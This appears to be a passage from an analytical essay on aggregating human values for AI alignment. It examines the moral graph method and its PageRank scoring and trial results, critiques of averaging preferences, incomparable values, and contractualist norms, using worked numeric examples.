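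On the parenting question, participants agreed that moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity was a gain in wisdom. Both values are meant to lead to a sense of achievement, and curiosity seemed the better way to get there. Participants didn't place either curiosity or a healthy family environment above the other, so the graph leaves those two unranked.

To pick a winner, the researchers use PageRank, an algorithm developed to rank web pages. In its standard form, the score of a value v is proportional to

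score(v) = 1 + d · Σᵤ score(u) / out(u)

where the sum runs over every value u with a link to v, out(u) is the number of links leaving u, and d is usually 0.85. Suppose participants judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. The scores are 1 for B, 1.85 for A and 2.57 for D. A and D have one incoming link each, but D scores higher because its link comes from a value that people already consider wiser than another. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone for the best person they know and then following the chain of referrals.

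### The trial

The researchers recruited 500 people representative of the US by age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97 per cent ended up with a values card. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links. It contained one small cycle, whose links the researchers ignored.

About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, 70 per cent said they learned something about other people's values, and 75 per cent said they gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also showed people their own value next to one that others judged wiser and one that others judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought their value's position was fair. An appendix says this result shows people endorsing the winning value ahead of their own, which is a stronger claim than the question supports.

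For comparison, two groups of 300 people used pol.is, a website where participants write statements and vote on one another's. An earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, had used pol.is to write principles for a language model, and some were as vague as "The AI should be fun". The moral graph did better than pol.is on every question about legitimacy, though part of its advantage may come from the personal interview rather than the graph.

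The researchers also used the abortion question to check whether values from people with relevant experience rise to the top. In 60 conversations, the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and these conversations produced 20 different values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", appeared in about 13 of them (22 per cent). As the researchers added more people's judgements, this value rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a simple vote count.

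The result is encouraging, but it concerns one value on one question, and people with relevant experience disagreed. The participant behind "Religious Adherence" said they would have had an abortion at college, so they may well have been among the 60. Their card ended up below another called "Faith-anchored personal growth". The trial also didn't train a model, so it couldn't show whether users would like answers from a model that followed the graph.

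### What averaging leaves out

Klingefjord and colleagues give two reasons for not averaging values. First, values depend on context. A single person in a city and a parent in a small town may each live by values that suit their circumstances, and averaging discards the information about which value works where. Second, people learn. Averaging treats views that someone has outgrown the same as views reached through experience, which the researchers call choosing "the fat middle of wisdom".

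The objection about context applies to a single list of weights for all situations. A designer could instead collect weights for each context c and average them separately:

U(x, c) = n · Σⱼ w̄ⱼ(c) · sⱼ(x)

This takes more questions but no new theory. The trial also offers some evidence that context matters less than the argument suggests. Participants saw values from their own scenario mixed with values from the other two, and chose which would be wise to apply. They picked values from their own scenario 38.2 per cent of the time and values from the others 38.3 per cent. The researchers rightly present this as a sign that the cards generalise. If a value drawn from abortion advice is just as likely to suit a question about homework, averaging across the two also loses less. The comparison is imperfect because participants saw only cards that resembled their own.

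The objection about learning is stronger. Repeating a survey, as Keswani and colleagues did with kidney patients, can show that people's weights have changed, but not whether the change is an improvement. For the moral graph, participants judge directly whether a change is an improvement, but the change is a fictional person's, and they judge it after reading an argument in its favour.

### The votes inside the graph

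The moral graph still relies on counting judgements. A majority vote creates each link, and PageRank then combines the results of those votes. The size of each majority is lost, as it is with majority labels for reward models, so a value that 60 per cent of people favour can beat a compromise that everybody ranks first or second.

Each link in the trial also rested on few votes. If 500 people judged three stories each, they cast 1,500 votes, an average of at most 15 for each of the 100 links. The average is lower once we exclude votes on stories that a majority rejected. The software showed people the stories closest to their own value, so each link depended on a handful of people who had raised similar concerns. This may favor people with relevant experience, but it could also let a committed group control the part of the graph that covers its concerns.

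PageRank scores can also depend on how finely the software divides values. Suppose two less wise values link to V and three link to W, with no other links. V scores 1 + 0.85 × 2 = 2.7 and W scores 3.55. If the software splits one of V's two supporting values into three slightly different cards, each with its own link, V's score rises to 4.4 and passes W's, although nobody has changed their mind. Near-duplicate answers cause a similar problem for reward models.

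GPT-4 has more influence on the result than any participant. It writes the cards, merges them, selects which pairs to compare and writes the story used to justify each change. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people, and hope to use real stories from participants' chats in future. One could measure this effect by writing a story for each direction of a change and counting how many people approve of both.

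The researchers expect to find no balancing value for questions that are really about power, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In such cases, they suggest giving people separate models or taking a vote.

### From one graph to institutions

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend these ideas from chatbots to institutions. They argue that values get distorted as they pass from people to organisations. For example, a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes "daily active users" for a social media platform and then quarterly revenue for investors. As a remedy, they propose "thick models of value", which record why something matters and how it relates to other values. The moral graph is their main worked example, and they propose applying the approach to AI assistants, negotiations between AI agents, markets and regulation.

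The moral graph paper also criticises written principles as ambiguous. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing, or explaining the concepts. Values cards are more specific, but a model still has to interpret them. A card listing several things to attend to doesn't specify how much each one counts when they conflict, so the model has to decide.

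*Full-Stack Alignment* describes work of this kind as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. All three creators of the moral graph co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent support for the method.

### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Zhi-Xuan, who also worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*, and three colleagues make the wider argument against adding up preferences. They point out that a preference shows only that someone ranks one option above another. It leaves out the reasons, which a system would need to predict what the person would want in a new situation. In their account, people evaluate options by several standards, such as helpfulness or beauty, weigh these evaluations against one another where they can, and then decide. Preferences result from this process and are useful evidence about values, but they aren't the values themselves.

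The wording of a question also affects what a preference means. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The total shows how many users would enjoy the model, but not whether they think it should exist, all things considered, and it ignores the claims of the copyright holders. Similarly, if most raters fail to notice a certain kind of insult, averaging their harmfulness ratings will train a model to miss it too.

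Treating preferences as values appears to be common. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values. They judged that 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for values, and that 87 per cent used some form of utility maximisation.

These percentages are less reliable than they look. Smart and colleagues chose their sample from papers up to 2024 that cite four influential papers on aligning language models and learning from human feedback, so it will naturally contain a lot of work on preferences. Readers gave the same answer about whether a paper defined values only 75 per cent of the time, with a kappa of just 0.22 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The broad finding is still credible, because McKinlay and colleagues reviewed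 a different set of papers and also found that definitions were often shallow or missing.

### Values that no single scale can compare

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people can always weigh their values against one another. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option and still not consider them equally good.

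We can tell this state from indifference by improving one option slightly. Suppose staying scores 8 on freedom and 2 on security, and moving scores 2 and 8. With weights of 0.5 each, both options total 5. If staying now scores 2.1 on security, its total rises to 5.05, and a weighted sum implies that the person should stay. Someone who was indifferent would agree, but someone who was torn will probably remain torn, and no single pair of weights can represent that.

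The philosopher Ruth Chang, whose work influenced the moral graph, thinks such options can be compared. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, Chang adds a fourth possibility, parity, to the usual three of one value being better than, worse than or equal to another. Chang now leads a publicly funded project on designing AI systems that handle hard choices in this way, according to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*.

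With a small change, the weighted sum can represent being torn between options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention utilities that are ranges instead of single numbers, and a range of weights can have a similar effect. Suppose the person regards any weight on freedom from 0.4 to 0.6 as reasonable, with the rest on security. Staying is then better than moving only if it has the higher total under every weight in the range. If staying scores 2.1 on security, moving wins by 5.60 to 4.46 when freedom has a weight of 0.4, so staying doesn't meet that condition. It would need a security score above 4.

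Incomplete preferences also weaken the theoretical case for adding up utilities, because Harsanyi's theorem assumes that each person can rank every pair of prospects.

### Norms that people could accept

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align each AI system with norms for its particular role, negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user without harming others. People who disagree about what makes a good life might still accept such norms, and negotiating them would take far less work than ranking every possible outcome. The researchers also argue that companies and governments are unlikely to build a system that impartially serves everyone's aggregate preferences, since they have no incentive to.

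Their approach is contractualist, like one interpretation of the Nash product, but they seek agreement on rules rather than a formula for choosing outcomes. They allow weighted sums in narrow settings without sharp moral dilemmas, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Heart allocation is narrow but full of moral dilemmas, so it isn't clear that their exception covers it.

People may not agree, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with this. A system could follow norms that people would accept if they negotiated. Where a system hardly affects outsiders, each group could run its own system. Where a system does affect outsiders, the parties have reason to agree on at least minimal safety standards.

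The second answer is convincing for personal assistants but doesn't work for a shared supply of donor hearts. The first requires somebody to predict the result of a negotiation that never happened, which will depend on what each party could expect without a deal. A hypothetical agreement may also lack the authority of real consent. According to *Paper in AI & Society (2025)*, the MINT research group's summary of work by the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, even crowdsourcing, human feedback and written constitutions don't sufficiently justify an AI system's answers or make them politically legitimate where reasonable people disagree about morality.

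### Every action implies a trade-off

Defenders of weighted sums can reply that an AI system has to do something, and whatever it does will favour one value over another. If it recommends staying rather than moving in the original example, it acts as if freedom counts for at least as much as security, so it is implicitly weighting the two values even if nobody has written the weights down.

The reply is right about each choice on its own, but it doesn't follow that one set of weights explains them all. Suppose a person who is torn chooses to stay on Monday, then chooses to move on Tuesday, even though staying now scores 2.1 on security. To make Monday's choice, the person must weight freedom at least as heavily as security, and to make Tuesday's, they must weight it less. No set of weights fits both choices, although neither was unreasonable.

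A traditional objection is that such a person can be exploited. They might swap the improved version of staying for moving, then swap moving for the original version of staying, and end up worse off than when they started. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has used such arguments to defend complete preferences. Drawing on work by Thornley and Petersen, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a person can avoid the trap by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. This works, but the right choice then depends on what the person was offered earlier.

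A private person can accept that, but it is harder to defend in a public system, where two similar patients could get different treatment because one case arose before the other. A public body therefore has good reason to set a rate of exchange and publish it, even if no true rate exists. People can object to the heart study's rate of exchange between life years and miles of travel, but a model interpreting a values card gives them no number to dispute.

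A negotiated norm can also fix weights. The US score for donated lungs is a rule that consists largely of weights, and a board adopted it after public comment. Its authority comes from that process and doesn't depend on the percentages measuring how much anyone values anything.

Unlike a transplant authority, an assistant advising one person can explain the downsides of each choice and leave the decision to the user. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant should handle hard choices this way. The order and emphasis of its explanation may still influence the decision, but the user can ask for more information or disagree.
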